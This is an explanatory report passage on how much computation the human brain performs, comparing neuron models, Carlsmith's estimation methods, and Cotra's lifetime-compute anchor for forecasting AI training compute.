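Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) matched the same simulated cell with far smaller models in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*. A temporal convolutional network has no memory, so at every step it has to process earlier input again to account for a spike from 30 milliseconds ago. A neuron doesn't have to, because its voltage and chemistry carry traces of earlier inputs.

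The Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron works similarly. It has a set of memory units, which are numbers that fade at different rates. Every millisecond, it feeds the recent activity of each synapse and the current values of the memory units into a small network with one hidden layer. The network's output updates the memory units, and a weighted sum of the memory units gives the predicted voltage and the probability of a spike. A variant called Branch-ELM first adds up the inputs on each stretch of dendrite and gives the small network only the totals.

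The number of parameters (adjustable values) gives a rough estimate of the compute needed to run these models. Each model uses each of its parameters about once per millisecond, in one multiply-add:

| Model of the layer 5 cell | Parameters | AUC for spikes | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 1,280 | 0.912 | 2.6e6 | 2.6e17 |
| Branch-ELM, smallest version | 5,329 | above 0.991 | 1.1e7 | 1.1e18 |
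| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | above 0.991 | 1.6e7 | 1.6e18 |
| ELM | 53,000 | above 0.991 | 1.1e8 | 1.1e19 |
| LSTM, an older type of network with memory | 266,000 | above 0.991 | 5.3e8 | 5.3e19 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 10 million | 0.991 | 2e10 | 2e21 |

The ELM models also update a record of activity at each synapse, which raises these figures by much less than a factor of ten.

With the same data and the same standard of accuracy, a type of model that suits the neuron better lowers the estimate for the whole brain from 2e21 to between 1e18 and 2e18 FLOP/s. Someone may yet find an even smaller model.

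Dendrites still seem to matter in these results. The integrate-and-fire model, which has none, did much worse than the others. The ELM neuron needed between 10 and 20 memory units, far more than simple neuron models usually have, and its accuracy dropped when Spieler and colleagues removed the hidden layer. However, plain addition within each branch worked well, so most of the complexity seems to lie in how the branches combine. Branch-ELM also did worse without information about which synapses are next to each other.

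A single ELM neuron can do some difficult tasks too. In one, it receives an image pixel by pixel and must determine whether a path connects two dots. It was right 77% of the time, while standard transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, failed to learn the task. But the ELM neuron in this test had about 100,000 parameters, many more than it needs to match the layer 5 cell, and it learned by a method that brains probably can't use. Spieler and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from this result about what real neurons can learn. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) connects ELM neurons into networks, with 1,024 in the main layer in one example, to study how such networks scale.

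### The branching-tree argument

The smallest Branch-ELM has only about four times as many parameters as the integrate-and-fire model. If a program processes every synapse every millisecond in both cases, including dendrites requires only about four times as much computation. Carlsmith presents a more general argument for expecting a small increase in computation, which he credits to Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and later a co-founder of Anthropic.

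In an artificial network, a unit can send its output to every unit in the next layer, so the number of multiplications grows quickly as the layers get wider. Dendrites instead form a tree, in which each branch passes its signal to just one larger branch on the way to the cell body. If each branch adds up its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the total, the neuron can't have more of these functions than it has inputs.

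Carlsmith gives the example of a neuron with 1,000 inputs, and allows 1 FLOP for each addition and 10 FLOP for each nonlinear function. Without dendrites, the neuron takes:

1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOP

If the dendrites form 10 subunits with 100 inputs each, and the cell body then combines their outputs, it takes:

10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOP

The second neuron can do more interesting things with only 11% more compute. Each subunit adds 11 FLOP, 10 for its function and 1 to add its output at the cell body. With at most 1,000 subunits, dendrites can add no more than 11,000 FLOP, or about 11 times the original compute. The seven-layer network uses so much compute partly because it connects every input to all 128 channels in its first layer, which a dendritic tree cannot do.

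Several experts found this kind of argument plausible, but Druckmann was sceptical. Spikes can travel back from the cell body into the dendrites, which lets branches affect one another. The argument also assumes that what happens in a branch can be calculated in about 10 FLOP.

Its main weakness is that it compares the dendrites with a neuron that processes all 1,000 inputs at every time-step. In many low estimates of the brain's compute, a synapse instead takes compute only when a spike arrives. If each synapse receives one spike a second, a neuron with 1,000 synapses receives an average of one spike per millisecond, so adding up its inputs takes only 1 FLOP per millisecond. If the program also has to calculate 100 dendritic functions every millisecond, even at 1 FLOP each, the compute needed goes up about 100 times, and with 1,000 functions it goes up about 1,000 times.

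A program might avoid much of this by recalculating a branch only when new input arrives. NMDA receptors make that harder, because their current keeps changing for tens of milliseconds after a spike. However, many models of dendrites use far fewer than 100 subunits.

### Human and rodent neurons

The simulated layer 5 cell came from a rat, and human neurons are larger. Pyramidal cells in layers 2 and 3 of the human cortex have 15,000 to 30,000 synapses each, according to *Unique membrane properties and enhanced signal processing in human neocortical neurons*. In simulations that Shapira and colleagues review, one of these human cells could produce about 25 separate NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 in a rat cell. They caution that NMDA spikes may not occur in all human neurons.

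In *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex* (2024), Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues turned the network-fitting method into a score called the Functional Complexity Index. They train artificial networks of the same size on models of different neurons, and a neuron scores higher the worse the network predicts it. They compared 12 human and 12 rat cells, according to PsyPost's *The secret to human cognition*. The human cells scored significantly higher, mainly because their dendrites have a larger surface and branch differently, and because their NMDA receptors are denser and respond more sharply to voltage. The Hebrew University of Jerusalem's press release for the version published in 2026, *The Secret of Human Intelligence*, suggests that the work could inspire AI systems made of more powerful units.

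The index shows which neurons are harder for a particular kind of network to predict, but it doesn't measure how many FLOP a human neuron needs. The ELM results show how much that number depends on the choice of network. Under the assumptions of the branching-tree argument, the difference in FLOP between human and rat neurons could be small. If each separate NMDA spike corresponds to one subunit, a human cell has 11 more subunits than a rat cell, which adds 121 FLOP to a calculation that already includes more than 10,000 synapses. The extra synapses would add more FLOP than that, but estimates based on the number of synapses in the human brain already include them.

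A larger dendrite doesn't necessarily have more influence on the neuron's output. *Enhanced Dendritic Compartmentalization in Human Cortical Neurons* (2018) reports direct recordings from human layer 5 cells. The far ends of human dendrites had a limited effect on the cell body compared with those of rats, even when they produced spikes. The far ends of human dendrites may do a lot of local computation that rarely affects whether the neuron fires.

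### The range of neuron multipliers

A neuron multiplier depends on the estimate it multiplies. Carlsmith's central figure of 1e15 FLOP/s works out to 10,000 FLOP/s for each of the brain's 1e11 neurons. Relative to that, the multiplier is about 1,100 for the smallest Branch-ELM, about 11,000 for the ordinary ELM neuron, and about 2 million for the seven-layer network. The 2 million figure is hard to defend now that a much smaller model predicts the same cell equally well.

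Dendrites account for only a factor of about four in the 1,100. The rest comes from the integrate-and-fire model, which already takes about 260 times Carlsmith's allowance because the calculation includes every synapse every millisecond. A forecaster whose estimate already updates every synapse at every time-step should multiply it by about four, because multiplying by 1,100 would count the time-steps twice.

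The multiplier could also be close to 1. Several experts told Carlsmith that a model with a few dendritic subunits would probably be adequate, and one recalled an estimate of about five. In the example with 1,000 inputs, five subunits would add 55 FLOP, or about 5%. Carlsmith still considers dendrites the largest source of uncertainty about the compute needed to determine when a neuron fires.

All the whole-brain figures also assume that every neuron is as complex as a layer 5 pyramidal cell. Shapira and colleagues put the number of neurons in the human cortex at about 16 billion, less than a fifth of the brain's total. Most of the others are small cells in the cerebellum with only a few short dendrites. If only the cortical neurons need the more detailed models, they would take about 3e20 FLOP/s with the seven-layer network and about 2e17 FLOP/s with the smallest Branch-ELM.

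## The cost of matching what the brain does

The input-output cost is the computing power needed to do what the brain does, without necessarily copying how. "What the brain does" could mean the spikes of every neuron, the behaviour of the whole brain, or the tasks people use their brains for. If single neurons turn out to be complex, that directly increases the computing power needed for a model that has to reproduce every neuron's spikes. A model that only has to behave like a brain, using roughly brain-like parts, needs somewhat more. The computing power needed to do the same tasks by any method goes up only if the neurons' extra computation helps with the tasks and simpler parts couldn't do it as efficiently.

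### Neurons, brains and tasks

In crabs and lobsters, a circuit of about 30 neurons produces the rhythms that move the stomach muscles. A model that matched every neuron would have to reproduce the spikes of all 30. A brain-like model would only need neuron-like units that together produce the rhythm, and many different settings would do. In 2004, Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the circuit and found that very different synapse strengths and cell properties could lead to much the same behaviour. A program that only had to do the task might switch the muscles on and off in the right order without simulating any neurons.

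Carlsmith suspects that such a program would work. But Eve Marder, a neuroscientist who studies this circuit, told him that the cells' biophysics also helps the circuit change smoothly from one mode to another, which most models can't reproduce. So whether the program works depends on how fully someone describes the task.

A model that reproduces every neuron's output, along with any other signals the cells exchange, is one kind of brain-like model. A brain-like model that does the tasks is, in turn, one way of doing the tasks. The lowest possible costs must therefore come in this order:

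doing the tasks ≤ brain-like model ≤ matching every neuron

Studying the brain can show that some amount of computing is enough, but not how much less would do, as in Carlsmith's comparison with an old bridge. Paul Christiano thinks the brain is close to maximally efficient on at least some tasks that use most of its resources. If he is right, studying the brain reveals more about the minimum than the bridge comparison suggests. Carlsmith did not investigate this.

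"Brain-like" is also a loose requirement. A program could divide its work between two hemispheres as the brain does, but do everything inside each hemisphere completely differently. Nobody has a principled rule for whether that counts as brain-like, so there is no single figure for the compute a brain-like model needs.

### Adding up the brain's signals

Carlsmith puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the signals between cells. Whatever happens inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing what the cell sends to other cells, so a model can leave out everything else. The main formula is:

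total FLOP/s = synaptic transmission + firing decisions + learning

Synaptic transmission is what happens when a spike arrives at a synapse. The compute needed to match it, in FLOP per second, is the number of synapses, times the spikes each one receives per second, times the FLOP per spike.

Neurons spike less often than many people assume. Older estimates often used about 100 spikes per second, and the experts Carlsmith consulted tended to use 1 to 10. But spikes take energy, and in 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated that the cortex has enough for its neurons to average only 0.16 spikes per second, or 0.94 if each spike is assumed to use less energy. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Recordings may give too high a figure because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of neurons in a cat's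 primary visual cortex hardly ever fire.

Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 spike per second. With 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, this gives:

1e14 × 0.1 = 1e13 spikes arriving at synapses per second, at the low end

1e15 × 1 = 1e15, at the high end

In the simplest case, each spike that arrives at a synapse takes 1 FLOP, which adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. The arithmetic doesn't have to be very precise. One study found that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough, compared with 32 bits for a standard FLOP.

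A real synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP per spike to calculate that curve. Many spikes release no neurotransmitter, apparently at random. Christiano thinks a program could imitate this randomness with little compute, while Erik De Schutter considers it an open question whether the brain controls it in some complicated way. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike, which more than covers Sarpeshkar's figure. Synaptic transmission then takes between 1e13 and 1e17 FLOP/s.

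Adam Marblestone, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, prefers the upper part of that range. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, his best guess is 10 to 100 FLOP per spike. He thinks a synapse might adjust its effect based on recent spikes, the concentrations of different ions, and neuromodulators, which are chemicals that regulate whole groups of neurons. But he would find thousands of FLOP per spike very strange, because a synapse contains a limited number of mechanisms, all of them noisy.

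A firing decision is the step from a neuron's inputs to a spike or no spike. Carlsmith allows between 100 and 1 million FLOP/s per neuron for this, or 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The top of the range is enough to run a single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron, which he thinks is more than necessary. By default he uses Izhikevich's simpler model, which takes 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain.

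Modeling firing decisions takes as much compute as modeling synaptic transmission, even though the brain has at least 1,000 times more synapses than neurons. This is because a synapse needs computation only when a spike arrives, once every 1 to 10 seconds, while the neuron model typically runs 1,000 steps per second. Christiano suggests that a program could use less compute by collecting a neuron's inputs over a longer period and then working out all its spikes at once.

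### The cost of learning

Learning is harder to estimate because nobody knows how the brain does it. Many of the changes involved are slow. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of dendritic spines (the small bumps on dendrites where many synapses sit) appear or disappear in two weeks, so a program could afford a lot of FLOP for each such change. Changes in synaptic weights are more frequent, and their cost depends on the learning rule:

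| Learning rule | How it works | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hebbian | A synapse changes strength depending on the activity of the neurons on both sides of it | 3 to 5 FLOP per update |
| Gradient descent | The system calculates which small change to each weight would most reduce its error | About twice the cost of the same network without learning |
| Benna-Fusi | Each synapse has several variables that change at different speeds, which helps new learning avoid overwriting old | 2 to 30 times the cost of a model with one number per synapse |
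| Second-order gradient descent | The system also calculates how quickly the error's slope changes | Far higher, and rises steeply with the size of the network |

Carlsmith found nobody who argued that the brain uses second-order methods. He allows up to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, but thinks the true figure could be less than 1. Lennie's energy figures weakly support a low number. More than half of the cortex's energy goes to ordinary signalling, so if computation is proportional to energy use, adding learning should less than double the total compute.

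The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggests that the brain may learn by adjusting its ion channels as well as its synapses. Neurons have far more ion channels than synapses, so learning could require much more compute than estimates based on synapses alone imply.

Brain cells also communicate in ways the formula leaves out. Neurons release neuropeptides, larger molecules that drift through the space between cells, but a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release one packet of them. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons but use only about 3% as much energy each. Gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between two cells, are a harder case. The neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith suggested treating each one as a synapse that updates at every time-step. Gap junctions would then dominate the total compute unless they were about 1,000 times rarer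 than ordinary synapses.

Carlsmith's best guess is that none of this changes the total much, though for gap junctions he relies mostly on neuroscientists treating them as minor. His overall range is 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. Three parts with a maximum of 1e17 each would add up to 3e17, but the inputs are too rough for the difference to matter.

### Where the neuron multiplier enters

A discovery about dendrites changes the cost of firing decisions. If S is the cost of synaptic transmission, L the cost of learning, F the cost of firing decisions and m the neuron multiplier, then:

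total = S + L + m × F

Firing decisions make up most of the total once m is larger than (S + L) ÷ F. If each part takes 1e15 FLOP/s when m is 1, the total is 3e15. Raising m to 5 brings the total to 7e15, a little more than double, and raising it to 1,000 brings the total to about 1e18, more than 300 times the original.

Now suppose that synapses and learning each take 1e17 of compute, while firing decisions still take 1e15. A multiplier of 5 on firing decisions then raises the total by only 2%, and one of 1,000 makes it six times larger. Firing decisions account for most of the total only when the multiplier exceeds 200. Complicated dendrites therefore change a forecaster's estimate less if it already assumes complicated synapses.

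The large multipliers already include synaptic transmission, because the seven-layer network and the ELM models take in spikes at the synapses and predict the neuron's output. A formula that uses these multipliers should therefore leave out S.

The multiplier might also affect learning. Gradient descent roughly doubles the computation a network needs because it sends an error signal back through every calculation. If the forward calculation includes detailed dendrites, the backward one might have to include them too. Marblestone expects dendrites to help the brain learn in this way, but he doesn't think it would take much computation. He puts the compute needed for learning within one or two orders of magnitude of 1 FLOP per spike.

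All this applies to a model that represents neurons one by one, which a brain-like model doesn't have to do. When researchers record from networks of thousands of neurons, they find that about 10 variables can describe most of the activity. Many neurons seem to carry the same information, perhaps because single neurons are unreliable. A model could replace such a group with a few units, and averaging would remove much of what is peculiar to each cell. Only the complexity that still affects the group would add to the compute the model needs. Carlsmith says this possibility would top his list for further work.

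### When complexity makes a task more expensive

Simulating a system's parts can take far more compute than doing the system's task. For example, the V100 graphics chip has about 2e10 transistors and runs at about 1e9 ticks per second. Someone who assumed 1 FLOP per transistor per tick would estimate that the chip performs 2e19 FLOP/s, but it actually performs about 1e14, which is 200,000 times less. If simulating a transistor properly took 100 FLOP per tick, the estimate would rise to 2e21 FLOP/s without any change in what the chip can do.

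An estimate based on a simplified model could also be too low, if the model leaves out something the task requires. But a neuron's extra computation raises the compute needed for the task only if it contributes to the result and no method using less compute could make the same contribution.

Artificial neural networks are evidence that less compute-intensive methods often exist. Engineers can usually replace the simple nonlinear function in a network's units with a different one without much harm. If real neurons are useful for similar reasons, the exact way they turn inputs into spikes may not matter much. Similarly, Christiano finds it hard to think of any function for which the Hodgkin-Huxley model would be a more useful building block than simpler units.

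Several experts argued that a neuron can't be computing much because so little information goes in and out. By a rough count, a neuron might receive 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second and send about 10. Carlsmith doesn't think this settles the question, because turning a small input into a small output can take a great deal of computation. Factoring is an example, though neurons don't appear to do it. Finding the two primes that multiply to make RSA-240, a number about 800 bits long, took about 900 years of processor time.

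### Scaling up from the retina

Another way to estimate the brain's computing power is to find a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, see how much computing the machine needs, and scale up to the whole brain. Carlsmith calls this the functional method. It doesn't use a model of the neuron, so a discovery about dendrites wouldn't change the calculation.

Moravec's figure of 1e9 calculations per second for the retina is the classic example. It covers edge and motion detection, but the retina also adapts to changes in light, anticipates where a moving object will be, and signals when an expected flash fails to appear. Researchers have since trained artificial networks to predict the spikes of ganglion cells, the neurons that send the retina's output to the brain. In 2019, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained a three-layer network on salamander retinas. Its predictions had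 a correlation above 0.7 with the real responses, where the maximum possible was about 0.8 because the cells respond differently each time they see the same stimulus. In 2017, Batty and colleagues trained a different type of network on primate retinas, and it captured about 80% of the variance that a model could explain.

Carlsmith estimates that these networks need about 1e7 and 1e8 FLOP/s per ganglion cell, compared with Moravec's 1,000. With a million ganglion cells, the whole retina takes 1e13 or 1e14. The results for the brain depend on what one scales by:

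| Scaled up by | Brain ÷ retina | Moravec | Three-layer network | Batty and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1e3 to 1e4 | 1e12 to 1e13 | 1e16 to 1e17 | 1e17 to 1e18 |
| Energy use | 4e3 | 4e12 | 4e16 | 4e17 |
| Mass or volume | 4e3 to 1e5 | 4e12 to 1e14 | 4e16 to 1e18 | 4e17 to 1e19 |
| Synapses | 1e5 to 1e6 | 1e14 to 1e15 | 1e18 to 1e19 | 1e19 to 1e20 |

The two kinds of estimate differ by a factor of at least 10,000 for the same tissue. This is partly because Moravec estimated what it takes to do the retina's job, while the networks have to predict the spikes of individual cells. The functions Moravec left out must also account for some of the gap, but Carlsmith would be surprised if they accounted for all of it.

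The network figures also depend heavily on how many cells share a network. The estimate of 1e7 FLOP/s per cell assumes that one network can serve 2,500 ganglion cells at once. In a typical experiment, it serves 5 to 15, which works out to about 2e9 FLOP/s per cell.

A network trained to predict the retina's outputs from its inputs already accounts for whatever the dendrites in between do. Scaling an estimate from the retina up to the whole brain is harder to justify. The retina probably changes less with experience than the rest of the brain, its signals flow mostly in one direction, and it lacks some of the dendritic effects that researchers have found in the cortex. If cortical neurons do much more computing than retinal ones, the scaled-up estimate would be too low.

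### Scaling up from the visual cortex

Image classifiers can be compared with the cortex. EfficientNet-B2, an artificial network, includes the right label among its five best guesses for about 95% of the images in a standard test, roughly the same as a person. It uses 1e9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images per second, so the network would need 1e10 FLOP/s to match their speed.

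To scale this up, Carlsmith has to guess how much of the brain does comparable work. He also has to guess how much larger the network would need to be to match people at classifying images under all conditions, since the classifiers of 2020 often failed on unfamiliar kinds of pictures.

| Guess | Share of the brain doing comparable work | Increase needed for human-level performance | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
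|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 1e13 to 1e14 |
| Middle | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 1e15 to 1e16 |
| High | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3e16 to 3e17 |

He admits that he basically made up the factor of 1,000. The share of the brain is no better supported, because the visual cortex does much more than label pictures. Carlsmith likens the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow replaces. In mice, the animal's own movements affect activity in the primary visual cortex. In one study of monkeys, the image on the screen explained more than 15% of the variance in firing for only about half of the neurons in that area. Marblestone thinks this part of the brain might be predicting future inputs and rewards, which would make a classifier the wrong comparison.

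The estimate depends on the task too. EfficientDet-D7, a network that also locates the objects in a picture, uses 300 times as much computation per image. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler got lower whole-brain figures, 1e12 and 1e13, from speech recognition and translation systems. Carlsmith treats the visual estimates as weak evidence that his main range isn't far too low.

### The limit set by the brain's energy

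The brain runs on about 20 watts. Landauer's principle, a result from physics, says that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much energy as heat:

k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38e-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the minimum is about 3e-21 joules. The brain can therefore erase at most:

20 ÷ 3e-21 ≈ 7e21 bits per second

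Ordinary arithmetic erases bits because the inputs can't be recovered from the answer. If a computer adds 5 and 3 and keeps only the 8, it could just as well have added 6 and 2. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one erases at least 8 bits, so 20 watts could power at most about 1e21 of them per second. An efficient digital circuit erases about 512 bits when it multiplies two 8-bit numbers, which lowers the limit to about 1e19 per second.

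These limits depend on power and temperature, so they stay the same however complex neurons turn out to be. They also make it hard to take the seven-layer network literally as a description of a neuron. Replacing every neuron with one would take 2e21 FLOP/s. Even with 8-bit numbers, that much ordinary arithmetic would erase at least 1.6e22 bits per second, more than twice what the brain's power allows, so neurons can't be carrying out the network's sums the way a computer would.

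The weak point is the step from erased bits to FLOP. Carlsmith explains it with his bridge analogy. Suppose every brick needs a pound of mortar, and the builders of the old bridge used at most 100,000 pounds. If the bridge is brick, it has at most 100,000 bricks, but if it is steel, we can infer little from the mortar about how many bricks it would take to replace it. Similarly, a brain that rarely erased bits could in theory do a lot of computing on very little energy. For example, a computer that keeps the sum and one of the inputs to an addition can recover the other input, so it has erased nothing.

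Most of the experts Carlsmith asked doubted that the brain runs close to the minimum energy that Landauer's principle sets for erasing a bit. The brain is warm and noisy, and its parts are large. A single spike in the cortex uses more than ten billion times that minimum. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel, to do anything as useful as a FLOP, which would put the limit below 2e19 FLOP/s. Michael Frank, who works on computers that avoid erasing bits, was less sure, and thought that some processes in the brain might come close to the theoretical ideal. As Carlsmith points out, the best of these arguments are about how much energy biology wastes, and hardly depend on Landauer's principle.

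The limit also says nothing about emulation, because a computer has to calculate movements that real molecules simply make.

Carlsmith also compared the brain with a V100 by how fast each moves information. Christiano estimates that the brain's neurons send about 1e11 bytes per second in total to their neighbours. A V100 moves 1e12 bytes per second to and from its memory, so if computing power scales with communication, the brain needs no more than the chip's 1e14 FLOP/s. But storing one byte for every synapse would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together perform 3e17 to 3e18 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives these estimates little weight because he did not investigate them in depth, but he thinks the approach may prove useful.

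### Carlsmith's conclusion and the experts who disagreed

From these methods together, Carlsmith concluded that 1e15 FLOP/s is probably enough to do the brain's tasks, given the right software, and he thought it unlikely that they require more than 1e21. His best guess for one kind of brain-like model is also about 1e15. Such a model would do the same tasks, so the tasks need no more compute than the model does, and may need less. He found the arguments for smaller numbers more convincing than those for larger ones, but noted that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than to show that less would not be.

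The experts he consulted disagreed about which neuron models are adequate. Anthony Zador believes that integrate-and-fire models, or something like them, capture what a neuron contributes. Eric Jonas thinks that active dendrites could conceivably add one to five orders of magnitude to the compute a simple model needs, and he has heard no convincing argument for a limit on how much information a neuron can store. Marblestone expects that a better understanding of neurons will help explain how the brain builds itself, but won't change estimates of its computing power by orders of magnitude. He also told Open Philanthropy that there is a real chance his own estimates rest on some basic confusion.

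Carlsmith did not choose a representative sample, and he suspects that the people who agreed to talk to him leaned towards low estimates. Several of them said that opinions on the question, sometimes including their own, depend a lot on gut feeling and on the tradition a person trained in.

Better data might not be enough to settle the argument. For most circuits in the brain, nobody knows what task the circuit performs, so nobody can check whether a simplified model still does it. Jonas and Kording tried standard neuroscience methods on a simulation of a simple 1970s microprocessor, the 6502, in which they could record and change anything. The methods revealed interesting patterns but did not explain how the chip processes information.

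One part of the case for high estimates has weakened since 2020. Carlsmith saw a general lack of evidence that dendrites dramatically change the compute required, with the seven-layer network as the main exception. The smaller networks that Spieler and colleagues later fitted to the same cell bring the network-based estimate down to about ten times the top of his range. They don't reduce the uncertainty about learning, which he counts among the largest in the whole estimate. Fitting a network to a neuron with fixed synapses shows how the cell responds to its inputs, but not what it would take to model how those synapses change.

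## The compute used in a human lifetime of learning

An adult brain can do skilled work only because it has spent decades learning. Lifetime compute is the total computation the brain does in those decades, so it seems a natural starting point for estimating how much training human-level AI will take.

### From a rate to a total

Cotra supposes that an intelligent person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to get from birth to peak productivity. At Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, this gives:

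1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

The length of time makes little difference. Stopping at age 18 gives 6e23 FLOP, and starting at conception adds less than a year. The calculation counts every second, including sleep, but leaving out eight hours a night would lower the total by only a third. The rate is far less certain, and any error in it carries straight over to the total:

| Assumption about the brain | FLOP/s | Lifetime compute in FLOP |
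|---|---|---|
| Low end of Carlsmith's range | 1e13 | 1e22 |
| Carlsmith's central figure | 1e15 | 1e24 |
| High end of Carlsmith's range | 1e17 | 1e26 |
| Every neuron takes as much as the smallest Branch-ELM | 1e18 | 1e27 |
| Every neuron takes as much as the seven-layer network | 2e21 | 2e30 |

A neuron multiplier that applies to the whole rate therefore raises lifetime compute by the same factor. If the multiplier applies only to firing decisions, the rate and lifetime compute both rise by a smaller factor.

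### The cost of changing synapses

Developers usually freeze a model's weights before they release it, so a forecaster estimating only the compute needed to run AI can leave out the compute used for learning. A brain keeps changing its synapses while it works, so an estimate of lifetime compute has to include the compute used for those changes.

Some estimates of the brain's FLOP/s already include learning. Carlsmith's range allows for it, so adding it to his 1e15 FLOP/s would count it twice. Estimates based on networks fitted to single neurons leave it out.

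If the brain learns by something like gradient descent, adding learning to an estimate that lacks it roughly doubles the total, from 1e24 to 2e24 FLOP, which is a tiny change compared with the uncertainty about the rate. Synapses with several variables each, as in the Benna-Fusi model, could raise the total to as much as 3e25 FLOP, a 30-fold increase that is not tiny compared with that uncertainty.

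Dendrites might affect both how much a brain computes each second and how much it learns from each experience. These effects would have opposite consequences for a forecast.

Suppose dendrites make the brain perform ten times as much computation but don't help it learn. Lifetime compute rises to 1e25 FLOP, but a developer could leave the dendrites out and train an equally good model with 1e24. Now suppose dendrites add almost no compute but let the brain learn ten times as much from each experience. Lifetime compute stays at 1e24, because growing up still takes 32 years. A network without this advantage would need ten lifetimes of experience, which takes 1e25 FLOP at the brain's rate.

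The experiments that fitted networks to a neuron don't show which case is more accurate, because they tested prediction, not learning. If Marblestone is right that dendrites help the brain learn without much extra computation, lifetime compute would be a poor guide to the compute a network without that help would need, even if the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s were exact.

### Why AI training might take 1,000 lifetimes

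Cotra's biological anchors method bases its estimates of the training compute for transformative AI on quantities from biology. One of its six hypotheses is that training will take about as much compute as a child's brain uses while growing up. This would require researchers to design networks and learning algorithms that are about as efficient as human learning. The hypothesis does not specify the model's size, so a developer might use the same compute to train a large model briefly or a small one for longer.

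Even if a human lifetime is the right comparison, Cotra expects AI training to take more compute, for four reasons. Her median estimate is 1,000 times as much, or 1e27 FLOP.

AI models need a lot of data. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, trained on 200 lifetimes of experience, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game StarCraft II, trained on 10,000.

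Cotra also expects a transformative model to take about ten times as much compute to run as a brain. Larger models generally need more data, so a model that takes ten times as much compute to run takes about 100 times as much to train.

Cotra's third reason comes from Paul Christiano's comparison of human inventions with their natural counterparts. The inventions typically used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to operate, but cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. She thinks lifetime compute is more like a manufacturing cost.

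Finally, babies may be born with evolved abilities, such as a feel for faces, the structure of language, or where one object ends and another begins. Researchers might be able to build the same abilities into a model, but finding out how would take trial and error. If the abilities weren't built in, the model would have to learn them at the start of training.

These reasons overlap, since a model without inborn abilities needs more data. The data figures also don't translate directly into compute. AlphaStar trained on 10,000 lifetimes of experience using only about 1e23 FLOP, a tenth of the compute in one human lifetime. That is 1e10 FLOP per second of experience, 100,000 times less than Carlsmith's figure for the brain. A model that used as much compute per second as the brain and needed as much experience as AlphaStar would take 1e28 FLOP to train.

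Comparing how fast people and machines learn a single skill can also mislead. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* points out that a teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars have logged millions. At 1e15 FLOP/s, 100 hours of driving lessons take 4e20 FLOP. The teenager's brain had already used more than a thousand times as much learning to see, move and guess what other people will do, and lifetime compute includes that earlier learning.

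Cotra calls the factor of 1,000 somewhat arbitrary. Her distribution around it has a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a long tail of higher values.

### If a lifetime were enough, someone could already have paid for it

Cotra's main objection to the lifetime hypothesis is economic. AlphaStar cost only about $1 million to train, and by 2020 several companies could have spent $30 million to $1 billion on a training run. Under the hypothesis, there is a large chance that a run of that size would have produced a transformative model. Cotra thinks that if that much money were enough, some company would already have trained one, or at least a model with a massive economic impact.

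The hypothesis also implies that AI was about to transform the economy with little warning. The value added by machine learning would jump from hundreds of billions of dollars a year to hundreds of trillions, and world economic growth would rise from about 3% a year to about 30% without passing through the rates in between. Investors who saw this coming would have valued AI companies far more highly than they did.

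To account for this, Cotra rules out any requirement below 1e23 FLOP. She also lowers the probability of requirements between 1e23 and 1e27, with smaller reductions towards the top of that range. This removes about 30% of the probability in the lifetime hypothesis and moves its median from 1e27 to 1e28.

She sees two ways the lifetime hypothesis could still be true. A much smaller model might be enough, one that runs on 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP/s and gets useful feedback every few seconds. It would have to be at least 1,000 times as efficient as the brain, which she doubts because human inventions rarely beat their natural counterparts by so much. Or researchers might build a brain-sized model that learns at least one important task as efficiently as a baby could. That would break sharply with the trend in how much data models need, and she knew of no plausible way to do it quickly. She gives the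 hypothesis a weight of 5%.

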